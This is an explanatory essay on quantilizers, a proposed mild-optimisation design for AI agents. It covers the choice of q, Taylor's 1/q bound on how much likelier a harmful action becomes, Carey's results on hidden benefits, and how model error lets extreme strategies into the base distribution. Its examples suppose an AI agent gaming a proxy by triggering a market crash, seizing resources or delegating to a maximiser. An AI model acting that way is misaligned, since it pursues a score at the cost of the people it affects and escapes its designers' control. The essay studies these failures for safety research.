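# Are quantilizers safe? Rare extreme strategies and the choice of q

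## What a quantilizer is and why the choice of q is disputed

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an AI agent that picks at random from the better actions in a trusted distribution, instead of taking the single action that scores best. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI safety, introduced it in 2015. Its main setting is q, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the share of the trusted distribution the agent picks from, so at q = 0.01 it draws from the top 1 per cent. A smaller q makes the agent do better by its own measure, but also makes it more likely to pick a harmful action if the trusted distribution contains one that scores well. The wiki entry *Quantilization* (2024), on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design, and most of the writing about it is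 theory.

### The problem with maximising

Taylor started from the expected utility maximiser, a common model of an ideal agent in AI. Its utility function gives every outcome a number, and it takes the action with the highest expected number. This can cause harm when the function leaves out something its designers care about. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, describes an agent that must make money on the stock market and whose utility function has no term for market crashes. If the most profitable plan causes a crash, the agent carries it out anyway. MIRI also describes an agent tasked with curing cancer, which might lower cancer rates by giving people some other terminal illness first.

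In both cases the agent ranks its actions by a proxy utility, a score that only approximates what the designers want. An action's hidden cost is the harm it does that the score leaves out.

Taylor's *Another view of quantilizers* (2016) explains why a proxy can be right nearly all the time and still not be good enough to maximise. The number of paperclips a factory makes is normally a fair guide to how useful the factory is to its owner, but a factory that makes an extremely high number is probably doing something the owner would hate. Suppose the designers know that the proxy is accurate on average over the actions people ordinarily take. A rare action contributes almost nothing to that average. If people take it one time in a million, the proxy can overrate it by a million points and raise the average error by only one point. So the guarantee is weakest for rare actions, and a maximiser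 will choose a rare action whenever it has the top score.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls this variety "extremal" Goodhart and stresses that it gives little warning, because the proxy can look sound under weak optimisation and fail only under strong optimisation. Not every flawed proxy fails this way. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the gap between the measure and the true goal. When very large gaps are rare but not vanishingly rare, pushing the measure up can lead to worse results on the true goal.

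### Why a threshold is not enough

The obvious remedy is a satisficer, an agent that accepts any action above some threshold instead of looking for the best one. *Mild optimization* (2025), another LessWrong wiki entry, tests the idea on an agent that has to paint one car pink.

A first attempt caps the utility function, so that it is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. But the agent can never be quite certain that the car is pink, so it still prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success to one with a 0.999 chance, and it keeps using resources to raise the probability. A better attempt puts the threshold on expected utility, so that any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success is acceptable. The agent can then paint the car and stop, but the rule doesn't favour that plan over an extravagant one with a 0.99999999 chance, which is also acceptable.

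In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong makes the stronger claim that an agent able to rewrite itself can often reach its target easily by becoming a maximiser, because a maximiser never does worse in expected utility than a satisficer in the same position. One of his readers gave an example. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse it and get 10. As a satisficer she will take the 9, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, below her target. As a maximiser she would choose the 10, raising her expected total to 9, so rewriting herself is the only way to meet her target.

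Other readers objected that an agent already above its threshold has no reason to change. That seems right, so "want" is too strong a word for the general case. The proposal still fails, because the satisficing rule permits the agent to become a maximiser or build one as a helper, and doesn't specify how likely either is. The choice among acceptable plans depends on whatever search procedure the agent uses. One commenter made the same point, that a satisficer isn't well defined until someone decides what it does when it has two ways to satisfy its goal.

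### The definition

Taylor's design supplies the missing part of the rule. It works in four steps.

1. The designers choose a base distribution: a probability distribution over actions that they trust, such as the actions a person might take, each with the probability that a person would take it.
2. The agent ranks these actions by proxy utility.
3. Starting from the top, it keeps actions until their total base probability reaches q, and discards the rest.
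4. It draws one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

The cut in the third step is made by total probability, not by the number of actions. Ten thousand bizarre plans with a total probability of one in a billion therefore count for only one billionth of the distribution. A crude way to approximate a 0.1-quantilizer is to draw a thousand actions from the base distribution, score them, and pick one of the best hundred at random.

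The first step requires trusting the distribution as a whole, but not any particular action in it. Demski and Garrabrant compare the distribution to a big heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random pick is very likely safe. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) gives the reason to trust human behaviour in this way. People who write a reward function may forget some possible failures, but they ought not to forget the mistakes they often make themselves.

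To define a quantilizer exactly, let γ(a) be the base probability of action a. Let H be the total base probability of all actions that score strictly higher than a, and T the total for all actions that score the same as a, including a itself.

- If H + T is at most q, the action lies inside the slice, and the agent takes it with probability γ(a)/q.
- If H is q or more, the action lies outside, and its probability is 0.
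- Otherwise the cut runs through a group of tied actions. They share the room that is left, q − H, in proportion to their base probabilities, so that a gets γ(a)/T × (q − H)/q.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) also treats ties at the cut this way. Proportional sharing ensures that no action gets a probability above γ(a)/q, whereas giving all the remaining probability to one tied action could push that action well past the limit.

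At q = 1 the slice includes every action, so the agent imitates the base distribution. As q falls towards 0, the slice shrinks to the top-scoring action, or actions if several tie, and the agent behaves like a maximiser over the actions that have some base probability. For values in between, MIRI describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

MIRI also argues that quantilizers avoid a problem with satisficers. Building a maximiser may be an excellent way to satisfice, but it is not in general a good way to quantilize. If people would very rarely hand their decision over to a maximiser, the base distribution gives that action a very low probability, and the quantilizer can multiply that probability by at most 1/q. This improves on a bare threshold but does not rule the action out, because an action with a small base probability and a high score is still in the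 slice the quantilizer samples from.

### Ten trading plans

An invented case based on the stock-market example illustrates the effect of q. An agent has ten possible plans. Each plan's score is its expected profit, in points, and its base probability is the share of human traders who would choose it. The first plan is an extreme strategy with the highest score, but it is actually disastrous.

| Plan | Score | Base probability (q = 1) | Probability at q = 0.5 | Probability at q = 0.1 |
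|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger a market crash and bet on it | 100 | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| Exploit a mispriced bond | 60 | 4% | 8% | 40% |
| Trade on a merger forecast | 50 | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Buy undervalued small firms | 40 | 10% | 20% | 0 |
| Follow price trends | 30 | 12% | 24% | 0 |
| Buy an index fund | 20 | 20% | 24% | 0 |
| Buy large, steady firms | 20 | 10% | 12% | 0 |
| Buy corporate bonds | 10 | 18% | 0 | 0 |
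| Buy government bonds | 5 | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| Hold cash | 0 | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| Average score | | 21.9 | 34.2 | 59.0 |

The five best plans make up 32 per cent of the base distribution, so at q = 0.5 the quantilizer keeps another 18 per cent. The index fund and the large firms tie for next best and together account for 30 per cent, so each keeps three fifths of its base probability. Dividing each surviving probability by 0.5 gives the fourth column. At q = 0.1 the three best plans make up exactly the top 10 per cent, and each becomes ten times as likely as in the base distribution.

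As the average score rises from 21.9 to 34.2 to 59, the chance of a crash rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50 to 1 in 10. At q = 0.01 the crash plan would fill the whole slice, so the agent would choose it every time. The apple comparison is a little too reassuring here, because a quantilizer sorts the heap by looks before it picks. A random pick from the whole heap is safe, but sorting puts the rotten apple on top if it is the shiniest.

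The best setting depends on how much harm the crash does. Suppose it does 1,000 points of harm that the score leaves out, and the other nine plans do none. Subtracting the expected harm from the average score gives 11.9 points for plain imitation, 14.2 for q = 0.5 and −41 for q = 0.1, so q = 0.5 is best. If the harm is only 100 points, q = 0.1 is the best of the three, with 49. If it is 2,000, imitation is best, with 1.9, and both quantilizers do worse than an agent that holds cash.

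The operators can't do this subtraction. If they knew the size of the hidden cost and which plan carried it, they could write it into the utility function and would need a quantilizer much less. They see only the score, which improves each time they lower q. Trial runs may not correct this impression, because five draws at q = 0.1 would pass without a crash about 59 per cent of the time. Demski and Garrabrant raise the same objection to the design in general. In their version, the operators choose an acceptable level of risk and derive q from it, and the risk level then becomes "a knob to turn that will seemingly improve performance, while increasing risk", up to a failure that may be sudden. They also ask how anyone could estimate the proxy's average error, and where trusted distributions come from.

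The theory does not supply a value for q either. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) studies a quantilizing agent whose reward signal is sometimes wrong. It takes the agent's threshold as given and leaves open whether an agent could adapt it over time. MIRI's announcement says that quantilization is no magic bullet and that much depends on how the designers specify the base distribution.

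A quantilizer is worth running only if some value of q is small enough to select actions clearly better than a person's usual ones and large enough to keep extreme strategies rare within the slice. The definition does not guarantee that such a value exists, so the dispute over q is about whether there is one as well as how cautious to be.

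## The bound on how much likelier a harmful strategy becomes

Whether a usable q exists depends on how fast the chance of harm grows as q falls. Taylor proved that no action is more than 1/q times as likely under a quantilizer as under its base distribution, which limits that growth. The other guarantees for quantilizers follow from this one, given some assumptions about the hidden effects of actions.

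### The proof

Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, and let γ(a) be the base probability of a, as before. The definition of Q(a) has three cases, and the bound holds in each.

- If the action lies inside the top slice, Q(a) is exactly γ(a)/q.
- If it lies outside, Q(a) is 0.
- If the cut runs through a group of tied actions that includes a, they share the room left in the slice in proportion to their base probabilities. That room is smaller than the group's total base probability, so Q(a) is less than γ(a)/q.

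So Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action. Summing over any group of actions gives the same limit for the group's total probability. Among the ten trading plans, the crash plan reaches the limit at q = 0.1. At q = 0.5, the index fund is 1.2 times as likely as under γ, below the limit of 2.

The proof doesn't use the utility function, so it would still hold if the agent ranked its actions by how much damage they do. As long as the agent draws from the base distribution, the limit doesn't depend on how well the designers wrote the proxy or how good the agent is at finding loopholes. This also means that a better proxy doesn't tighten the limit. A maximiser has no comparable limit. If the best-scoring action has a base probability of one in a trillion, the maximiser takes it every time, which is an amplification factor of a trillion.

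Restricting a distribution to any part with total probability p multiplies the probability of anything in that part by at most 1/p. In *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021), Carey applied this to language models such as GPT-3, which generate human-like text. A model that continues a prompt draws from texts that begin with that prompt, so it can be treated as a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a human would write the prompt, which is usually tiny. If a human would write the prompt one time in a billion, a harmful text can be a billion times likelier than it is in human writing at large. Carey concluded that any quantilizer guarantee for such models is very weak.

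That is a worst case, which arises only if the harmful text always begins with that prompt. But it means the operators need to trust what people write after that particular prompt, not just human writing in general.

### Expected cost and the chance of disaster

Let h(a) be the hidden cost of action a, and suppose for now that it is never negative. One draw from the base distribution γ has an expected hidden cost of k, the sum of γ(a)h(a) over all actions. The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is the sum of Q(a)h(a). Since Q(a) is at most γ(a)/q for every action, this sum is at most k/q.

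According to MIRI, the average cost of relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that of relying on the base distribution. This multiple is the same for every possible cost function, so the operators don't have to know what the hidden costs are or which actions carry them. They need k only to convert the multiple into an amount.

If the crash in the trading example does 1,000 points of hidden harm, k is 10, because one trader in a hundred would cause it. The bound is then 20 points at q = 0.5 and 100 at q = 0.1. The actual expected harm equals the bound in both cases, because the crash plan has the top score. If the harm came from buying government bonds instead, neither quantilizer would cause any, because both discard that plan.

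Here, an expected cost of 100 points means a 90% chance of no harm and a 10% chance of 1,000 points of harm. Operators who mainly fear a single catastrophe will care more about its probability, which the same argument also bounds. If every extreme strategy has a cost of 1 and every other strategy has a cost of 0, then k equals ε, the total base probability of extreme strategies, and the expected cost equals the probability that the agent picks one of them. That probability is therefore at most ε/q, and since no probability exceeds 1, the full bound is min(1, ε/q).

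The chance of disaster is the base probability of the extreme strategies that rank in the top q, divided by q. If ε is no larger than q and all of them rank there, the quantilizer chooses each one with probability exactly γ(a)/q, and the bound is exact. If only half of them, by base probability, rank there, the chance is ε/(2q). If ε is larger than q, they can't all fit in the top q, and disaster is certain if they fill it.

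For extreme strategies, the worst case of this bound is close to the normal case, because they score very high by definition. A trader who types three extra zeros into an order will probably lose money, so that action scores low and a quantilizer discards it. A quantilizer can therefore be less likely than the people it imitates to make ordinary blunders, but it is more likely than they are to carry out harmful plans that score high.

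Suppose that ε is one in a million and that the extreme strategies outrank everything else.

| q | Amplification factor | Chance of an extreme strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | Certainty |

Each tenfold cut in q multiplies the risk of disaster by ten until disaster is certain. If the operators' estimate of ε is wrong, their estimate of the risk is wrong by the same factor. For example, if they believe ε is one in a million but it is really one in ten thousand, then q = 0.001 gives a disaster one time in ten instead of one time in a thousand.

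### Why no other policy has a better guarantee

Taylor proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected score of all policies whose expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the cost function is.

In the proof, an adversary knows the policy and chooses the cost function. Suppose a policy P takes some action a* with probability greater than γ(a*)/q. The adversary gives a* a hidden cost of 1/γ(a*) and every other action a cost of zero. The base distribution then has an expected cost of γ(a*) × 1/γ(a*), which is 1. The policy's expected cost is P(a*)/γ(a*), which is more than 1/q, so the policy violates the requirement. Any policy that meets the requirement must therefore take each action a with probability at most γ(a)/q.

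The policy with the highest expected score under these caps gives the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on down the ranking until the probability runs out. This happens when the actions used have a total base probability of q, so the policy is a quantilizer. Any policy that gives probability to a worse action while a better one is below its cap could raise its expected score by moving some of that probability to the better one.

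Suppose a designer distrusts the crash plan and builds an agent that always exploits the mispriced bond. It scores 60, slightly more than the 0.1-quantilizer's 59. But only 4 per cent of traders would choose that plan, so the agent's amplification factor is 25. If the adversary gives the bond plan a hidden cost of 25 points, the base distribution has an expected cost of 1, but the agent loses 25, which leaves it with 35. The quantilizer loses at most 10 points to any cost function whose base average is 1, so it keeps at least 49.

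*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the theorem to cover any policy. If 1/q is the largest factor by which a policy raises any action's probability above its probability under the base distribution, then the q-quantilizer has an expected score at least as high as the policy's and a worst-case hidden cost no higher. If the policy takes an action that has zero probability under the base distribution, the factor is infinite and the policy's worst-case hidden cost has no limit.

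This counts against a common compromise between imitation and optimisation, in which an agent maximises its score minus a penalty for unusual actions. *When to use quantilization* points out that such an agent tends to settle on one fixed action. That matters most when the choices are very fine, such as the exact angle of a robot's joint, because any single choice then has a base probability close to zero. The penalty may steer the agent towards an ordinary-looking angle, but the adversary can still put all the hidden harm on that angle. A quantilizer spreads its choice over many actions, so harm concentrated on any one of them affects it less.

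Assuming an adversary is very pessimistic, though. Nobody hides costs from an AI agent the way the adversary in the proof does, and designers usually know something about where harm is likely. An agent that always holds cash has an amplification factor of 12.5, which gives it a worse guarantee than the 0.1-quantilizer, yet most people would expect it to cause less harm. The theorem identifies the best policy for operators who know only how harmful the base distribution is on average, so operators who know more may be able to do better.

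### A proxy that is accurate on average

Taylor's *Another view of quantilizers* reaches the same design from Goodhart's law. Let g(a) be the proxy value of an action a and f(a) its true value. The designers don't know f, only that the error |g(a) − f(a)| averages at most k when actions are drawn from the base distribution. They want the policy with the highest guaranteed average of f, and they can also choose to do nothing, which is worth zero.

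Now let an adversary choose f. The adversary never sets f above g, because that would use part of the permitted error to help the agent. So g − f is never negative, and it behaves like a hidden cost whose base average is at most k. The adversary does the most damage by putting the whole error on the action that the policy amplifies most. If that amplification factor is 1/q, the policy's guaranteed value is its average score minus k/q. For any given factor, a quantilizer has the best average score, so the best policy is a quantilizer for some q. The exception is when even the best quantilizer has no positive guaranteed value, and then the agent should do nothing.

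The guarantee requires operators to know only k, whereas the earlier comparison of settings for the trading agent required knowing which plan was harmful and how harmful it was. With k = 10, the guarantee gives the same values as that comparison at q = 1, 0.5 and 0.1. If k were 25, the guarantee would be negative at every q. Operators can also use the formula to help choose q, but only if they have a figure for k.

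Such a figure may be hard to get. In the discussion under *When to use quantilization*, a reader raised the case of teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores, some of whom teach to the test. A school acting as a quantilizer would hire at random from the teachers above some threshold. The reply was that this works best when the pool contains a fixed, finite amount of "counterfeit performance", meaning scores that don't reflect real teaching. Nobody had yet given an argument that the amount is limited, and all the teachers might be exploiting the test as far as they can. In that case, k is already large before the school selects anyone. The same could be true of any base distribution drawn from people who are already rewarded on the proxy.

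### What if actions also have hidden benefits?

The proof that expected hidden cost is at most k/q assumes that hidden cost is never negative. But real actions can also do good that the score leaves out, which can make their hidden cost negative. Carey analyzed how this affects the guarantee.

Carey splits an action's true performance into an explicit reward, which the agent sees, and an implicit reward, which it doesn't. The hidden cost is the negative of the implicit reward, so a hidden benefit counts as a negative cost. The demonstrations that make up the base distribution must have an average hidden cost of at most k, and in that average the hidden benefits of some actions offset the hidden harms of others. In Taylor's Goodhart version they can't offset each other, because errors in both directions add to the average.

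The results depend on whether hidden harms and hidden benefits have a limit, which the table calls c.

| Hidden harms | Hidden benefits | Guaranteed value of a quantilizer with q below 1 | Policy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | None | Average score − k/q | A quantilizer for some q |
| No limit | At most c | Average score − k/q − c(1 − q)/q | A quantilizer for some q |
| At most c | No limit | Average score − c | Maximiser or imitator |
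| No limit | No limit | None | Imitator |

The extra term in the second row is easy to verify. If no action has a hidden benefit greater than c, then h(a) + c is never negative, and the original argument applies to it. The base average of h(a) + c is at most k + c, so the quantilizer's average is at most (k + c)/q. Subtracting c again gives an expected hidden cost of at most

k/q + c/q − c = k/q + c(1 − q)/q.

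The extra term is zero when q = 1 and close to c/q when q is small. At small q, a possible benefit of one point therefore weakens the guarantee almost as much as one point of average harm.

The trading plans show why benefits do this. At q = 0.1 the quantilizer discards seven plans, which make up 90 per cent of the base distribution. Suppose each has a hidden benefit of 10 points, perhaps because steady investors give firms cheap finance. These benefits add 9 points to the base average, so the crash plan, with a base probability of 1 per cent, could do 900 points of harm and the average hidden cost would still be zero. The quantilizer loses all the benefits and takes the crash plan one time in ten, for an expected hidden cost of 90, which matches the formula with k = 0 and c = 10. Its average score of 59 becomes a true value of −31, while the true value of plain imitation remains 21.9.

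When the harms have a limit, quantilizing is never the best choice. A maximiser is guaranteed its top score minus c, and an imitator is guaranteed its average score minus k. Against a quantilizer, the adversary can assign the full harm c to every action in the slice and offset this with large benefits on the actions the quantilizer discards. The quantilizer is then left with its average score minus c, which can't be better than the maximiser's guarantee because an average can't exceed the top score.

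With k = 10 and harms of at most 30 points, the maximiser in the trading example is guaranteed 70 points, the 0.1-quantilizer 29, the 0.5-quantilizer 4.2 and the imitator 11.9. With harms of up to 500 points, the maximiser's guarantee falls to −400 and the imitator's is the highest. Carey's theorem as written is slightly too strong, since it places every policy's guarantee at or below both the maximiser's and the imitator's. The maximiser's guarantee of 70 is a counterexample because it exceeds the imitator's 11.9. The proof supports the weaker claim that no policy's guarantee exceeds the larger of the two, which is enough for Carey's conclusion.

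If neither harms nor benefits have a limit, any policy that departs from imitating the base distribution loses the guarantee. It must take at least one action more often than the base distribution does, and at least one other less often. Carey's adversary picks any positive number α, gives the first action a hidden harm of α divided by its base probability, and gives the second a hidden benefit of α divided by its own base probability. The expected harm and benefit cancel exactly under the base distribution. Under the policy, the expected harm is larger, and raising α widens the gap without limit.

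For example, with α = 100 the merger plan does 2,000 points of harm and the index fund does 500 points of good. Human traders would choose the merger plan 5 per cent of the time and the index fund 20 per cent of the time, so the effects cancel on average. The 0.1-quantilizer chooses the merger plan half the time and never chooses the index fund, so it loses 1,000 points on average. Even a quantilizer with q = 0.99 has no guarantee, because the adversary can always use a larger α.

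It isn't clear which of these cases matches the world. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey dismisses a limit on harms as unrealistic because people and AI systems can do astronomical harm. For a fully general, autonomous task, Carey thinks the right model is the one with no limits in either direction, in which only imitation is safe. Taylor's original assumption might fit some narrower tasks, if the designers put everything important into either the utility function or the demonstrations and the agent doesn't make very large unseen benefits rarer. Carey leaves open whether any useful task meets these conditions. Carey's experiments don't settle this, since they used simulated control tasks and a video game, where actions have no consequences outside the simulation.

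### Butterfly effects

Taylor had already raised the possibility of large hidden effects in both directions. Small acts can have large, distant effects, so most ordinary actions could be either very good or very bad in the long run. The average hidden cost of human behaviour would then look small only because huge harms and huge benefits cancel, and a quantilizer might keep most of the harms and lose the benefits. MIRI lists this among the known weaknesses of the design. Carey's construction with α is an exact version of the same objection.

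Suppose half of all ordinary actions do a million points of hidden harm and the other half do a million points of hidden good. The net k is zero, but c is a million, so at q = 0.1 Carey's formula allows an expected hidden harm of nine million. In Taylor's Goodhart version the two halves don't cancel, so k is a million and k/q is ten million. Both upper bounds are correct but useless, because no action in the example can do more than a million points of harm.

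The agent may do no harm even when the bound guarantees nothing. The quantilizer keeps more of the harms than the benefits in expectation only if the score is related to the hidden effects. If it isn't, the top slice should contain about the same mix of harms and benefits as the rest of the distribution, so the expected effects still cancel. For example, someone who chooses a sandwich by its taste has no reason to expect worse butterfly effects than someone who chooses at random.

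The objection is stronger against an agent that can foresee these chains of events, and Taylor's version supposes that a superintelligence could predict which actions are good or bad. Such an agent would rank a trading plan by all the profit it leads to, including profit from a long series of accidents. Some of those accidents would hurt other people, but the score would count only the profit. So the problem probably grows as the agent gets better at prediction. For an agent that predicts no further ahead than its human models, most distant effects should cancel out. But this is only a plausible argument, and it depends on an assumption about how the score and the hidden effects are related, which the 1/q bound doesn't need.

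### Does hidden cost need an upper limit?

A commenter on Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022), an essay about building quantilizers from language models, claimed that the safety guarantee relies instead on the hidden cost of each action being "bounded above", where hidden cost is proxy utility minus actual utility. Jermyn agreed, and doubted that useful limits on the cost exist.

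Carey's theorem instead requires a lower limit on hidden cost, which is the same as an upper limit on hidden benefit, since a benefit is a negative cost. It sets no upper limit on cost. Suppose one action has a base probability of one in a billion and a hidden cost of a billion points, and no other action has a hidden cost. Then k is 1, and a 0.1-quantilizer has an expected hidden cost of at most 10. These figures would be the same if the action were a thousand times rarer and a thousand times worse. Taken literally, the comment describes an upper limit on cost and no lower limit. Carey found that in that case a maximiser or an imitator always has a guarantee at least as good as a quantilizer's.

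A worry close to the one in the comment is still sound. The guarantee is useful only if k is small and the operators can tell that it is, and an upper limit on cost would help. If no action can cost more than M, extreme strategies add at most ε × M to k, but without a limit they can add any amount.

Watching people wouldn't necessarily reveal it either. If people choose an action one time in a million, a record of 10,000 human decisions has about a 99 per cent chance of not containing it. If that action does a trillion points of harm, it adds a million to k, yet the operators would see a clean record and conclude that k is small. So Jermyn's scepticism makes sense as a doubt about k, even though the stated condition is the wrong way round. To rely on the bound, operators need some reason besides a clean record to think that extreme strategies are rare in the base distribution.

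## How extreme strategies get into the base distribution

Extreme strategies can enter the base distribution in three ways. Real people occasionally act disastrously, a learned model of people makes errors, and prompting such a model for exceptional ability can make it produce text that no trustworthy person would write. The combined probability of these strategies is ε, and a quantilizer can multiply it by up to 1/q, whatever the source.

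### What people do

Suppose the base distribution is what people would do in the agent's position. A few people are reckless and a few are malicious, but only their high-scoring plans count towards ε. If the proxy is profit, a trader who crashes the market out of spite will probably lose money, whereas one who bets on a crash and then causes it makes a lot. People who pursue the proxy ruthlessly therefore add more to ε than people who only want to do harm.

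Operators have some control over ε because they choose whose behaviour to copy. If one trader in 10,000 would cause a crash for profit, and one in a hundred of those would find a workable way to do it, ε is one in a million. Copying only traders with a long clean record might lower ε, but it might also do very little, since a trader who would cause a crash only when a rare opportunity came up has a clean record until then.

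History gives some reassurance about the worst outcomes. No one has ever gained control over all of humanity, so a plan that achieves this must be extremely rare in human behaviour. But many people have tried to conquer whatever they could reach, so history is stronger evidence that such attempts fail than that people don't make them. A quantilizer ranks plans by expected score, so it would discard the hopeless attempts and keep any that had a good chance of working.

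### Delegating to a maximiser

People can also cause a disaster by building or running a system that maximises the proxy. MIRI expects a quantilizer, unlike a satisficer, to avoid doing this if it is "bizarre" under the base distribution. MIRI makes a similar claim about seizing control of resources.

Both claims depend on how rare the behaviour is compared with q. Let d be the total base probability of all plans that put a powerful maximiser in charge. The quantilizer picks one of these plans with probability at most d/q. The actual probability is probably close to d/q, because a powerful maximiser gets a higher score than almost anything a person would do directly, so these plans should rank near the top. If d is one in a thousand and these plans rank at the very top, a 0.001-quantilizer picks one every time, even though only one person in 1,000 would.

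So "bizarre" has to mean "much rarer than q". Plans that delegate to a dangerous maximiser are extreme strategies, so their base probability, d, is part of ε, the base probability of all extreme strategies. MIRI's argument shows that a quantilizer has no tendency to delegate beyond what its base distribution and its score give it, but it doesn't show that d is small.

The size of d depends on the task. Hardly anyone would write an optimising program to paint a car pink, but many trading firms already use software that searches for the most profitable trades. Most of this software is too weak to cause a disaster, so d includes only the attempts that produce a dangerously powerful optimiser. Suppose one trader in 1,000 would try to build a very powerful optimiser, and one attempt in a million would succeed. Then d is one in a billion, and at q = 0.001 the quantilizer delegates one time in a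 million. If better tools raise the success rate to one in 1,000, d rises to one in a million and the quantilizer delegates one time in 1,000.

The traders in this example have better tools but are no more reckless than before, and the quantilizer selects the attempts that work. A base distribution that was safe when people had weak tools may therefore become unsafe when the same people have strong ones. The total also has to include every form of delegation, such as hiring a firm that runs the maximiser or adding a few lines of code that turn an existing program into a maximiser. Each form might be very rare, but the quantilizer's risk depends on their combined probability.

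### Errors in a learned model

Nobody can write down the exact probability of everything a person might do, so the base distribution would probably come from a machine learning model trained to imitate people. The model's errors can add extreme strategies to the distribution that people would never choose.

Total variation distance is the standard measure of the size of such errors. Let γ be the distribution the operators trust and γ̂ the learned one. The total variation distance between them, τ, is the largest difference between the total probabilities they assign to the same group of actions. It equals half the sum of |γ̂(a) − γ(a)| over all actions. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when no action has positive probability under both.

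The effect on the quantilizer's guarantee follows in three steps.

1. Under γ, the extreme strategies have total probability ε.
2. No group of actions differs by more than τ between the two distributions, so under γ̂ the extreme strategies have total probability at most ε + τ.
3. A quantilizer that draws from γ̂ multiplies this by at most 1/q, so it picks an extreme strategy with probability at most (ε + τ)/q.

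In the trading example, suppose the learned model gives the crash plan a probability of 1.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent, gives holding cash half a percentage point too little, and is otherwise correct. Then τ is 0.005. At q = 0.1 the chance of a crash rises from 10 to 15 per cent, which is the largest increase the formula allows.

If τ and q are both 0.001, the bound is at least 1, so it guarantees nothing, even if ε is zero and the people being imitated would never choose an extreme strategy. The model could have put all 0.1 per cent of the probability it misplaced on extreme strategies, which would then fill the slice.

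The table gives the highest possible chance of an extreme strategy when ε is one in a million.

| Model error τ | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.00001 | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 910 | 1 in 91 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | No guarantee |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10 | No guarantee | No guarantee |

Even an error of one in 100,000 matters more for the probability of extreme strategies than everything people do. An error of 0.001 is small by ordinary standards, since someone shown a single plan could correctly guess whether it came from γ or γ̂ at most 50.05 per cent of the time.

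Training doesn't reliably remove errors of this kind. When a model learns by prediction, its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what the person actually did. Suppose a model is perfect except that it moves 0.1 per cent of its probability onto plans that no one would ever choose, taking the same fraction from everything people do. Its average loss rises by −ln(0.999), or about 0.001, for a whole plan, which is about a millionth per word if the plan is a thousand words long. The loss therefore hardly penalises a model for leaving a little probability on things people never do, although it heavily penalises ruling out something they do.

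Some of this misplaced probability results from good prediction. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) studies agents that are penalized for departing from a learned imitator. It argues that an imitator with limited data has to give meaningful probability to some actions the trusted person would never take, because the data don't rule them out. An agent can therefore stay close to the imitator without staying close to the person. The same is true of a quantilizer, and the problem should be worst in unfamiliar situations, where the model has the least data.

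The bound (ε + τ)/q assumes the worst case, in which all the misplaced probability falls on extreme strategies. Most of a language model's mistakes, however, are probably muddled or pointless plans that score badly. If only a fraction f of the misplaced probability falls on extreme strategies, the chance of picking one is at most (ε + fτ)/q. With τ = 0.001, the errors add a tenth as much to this bound as the people do in the table's example if f is one in 10,000, and ten times as much if f is one in a hundred. No one seems to have a good way to estimate f, and the quantilizer's ranking filters out the errors that score badly, leaving those that score well.

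Model error also makes the guarantee on expected hidden cost depend on an upper limit to how much harm an action can do. Taylor's bound of k/q needs no such limit when the base distribution is known. But if the distribution is learned and hidden costs lie between 0 and M, an error of τ can raise its average hidden cost by up to τM, so the bound becomes (k + τM)/q. Suppose k is 10 points, τ is 0.001 and the worst action does a million points of harm. At q = 0.1 the bound rises from 100 points to 10,100. Without an upper limit, the model can put a tiny probability on an action with an enormous cost, and the guarantee no longer holds. So the comment on Jermyn's essay that called for an upper limit on hidden cost was mistaken about Taylor's theorem, but it is right about a quantilizer that samples from an imperfect model.

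### When the model predicts too well

A very accurate model can cause a different problem. One objection in online discussion of quantilizers was that a very good predictor of one person would assign nearly all its probability to one next action, leaving the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. Any remaining spread would then reflect the learning algorithm more than the person.

Suppose the model gives 99.9 per cent probability to the person's usual action and spreads the other 0.1 per cent over everything else. At q = 0.1, the other actions can make up at most 1 per cent of the quantilizer's choices, so the quantilizer nearly copies the person. To do much better, it needs a q of around 0.001. All its choices can then come from the leftover 0.1 per cent. If half of that is real human variation and half is model error, about half of what the quantilizer does could result from error.

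One reply was that people often fail to choose a plan because it didn't occur to them, not because they rejected it. The designers could vary the starting conditions and ask the model what the person would do in each case. They might reorder a list of options, make the room slightly warmer or colder, or suppose that the person had just been thinking of some random words. The resulting spread of actions would come from the person's own judgement. The same reply included the caveat that each variation can go wrong. For instance, changing the temperature is a bad way to vary a decision about whether to wear a jacket.

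This seems a reasonable answer for modest amounts of variation. It works less well if the task needs a plan that the person would think of only one time in a million, because the model has to predict behaviour in odd circumstances for which it probably has little data. The designers could instead copy many different people, which gives more real variation, but such a group is also more likely to include someone reckless. A quantilizer needs some unusual behaviour in its base distribution to improve on ordinary behaviour, and it is hard to add useful unusual behaviour without also adding some that is dangerous.

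### Asking a model for great ability

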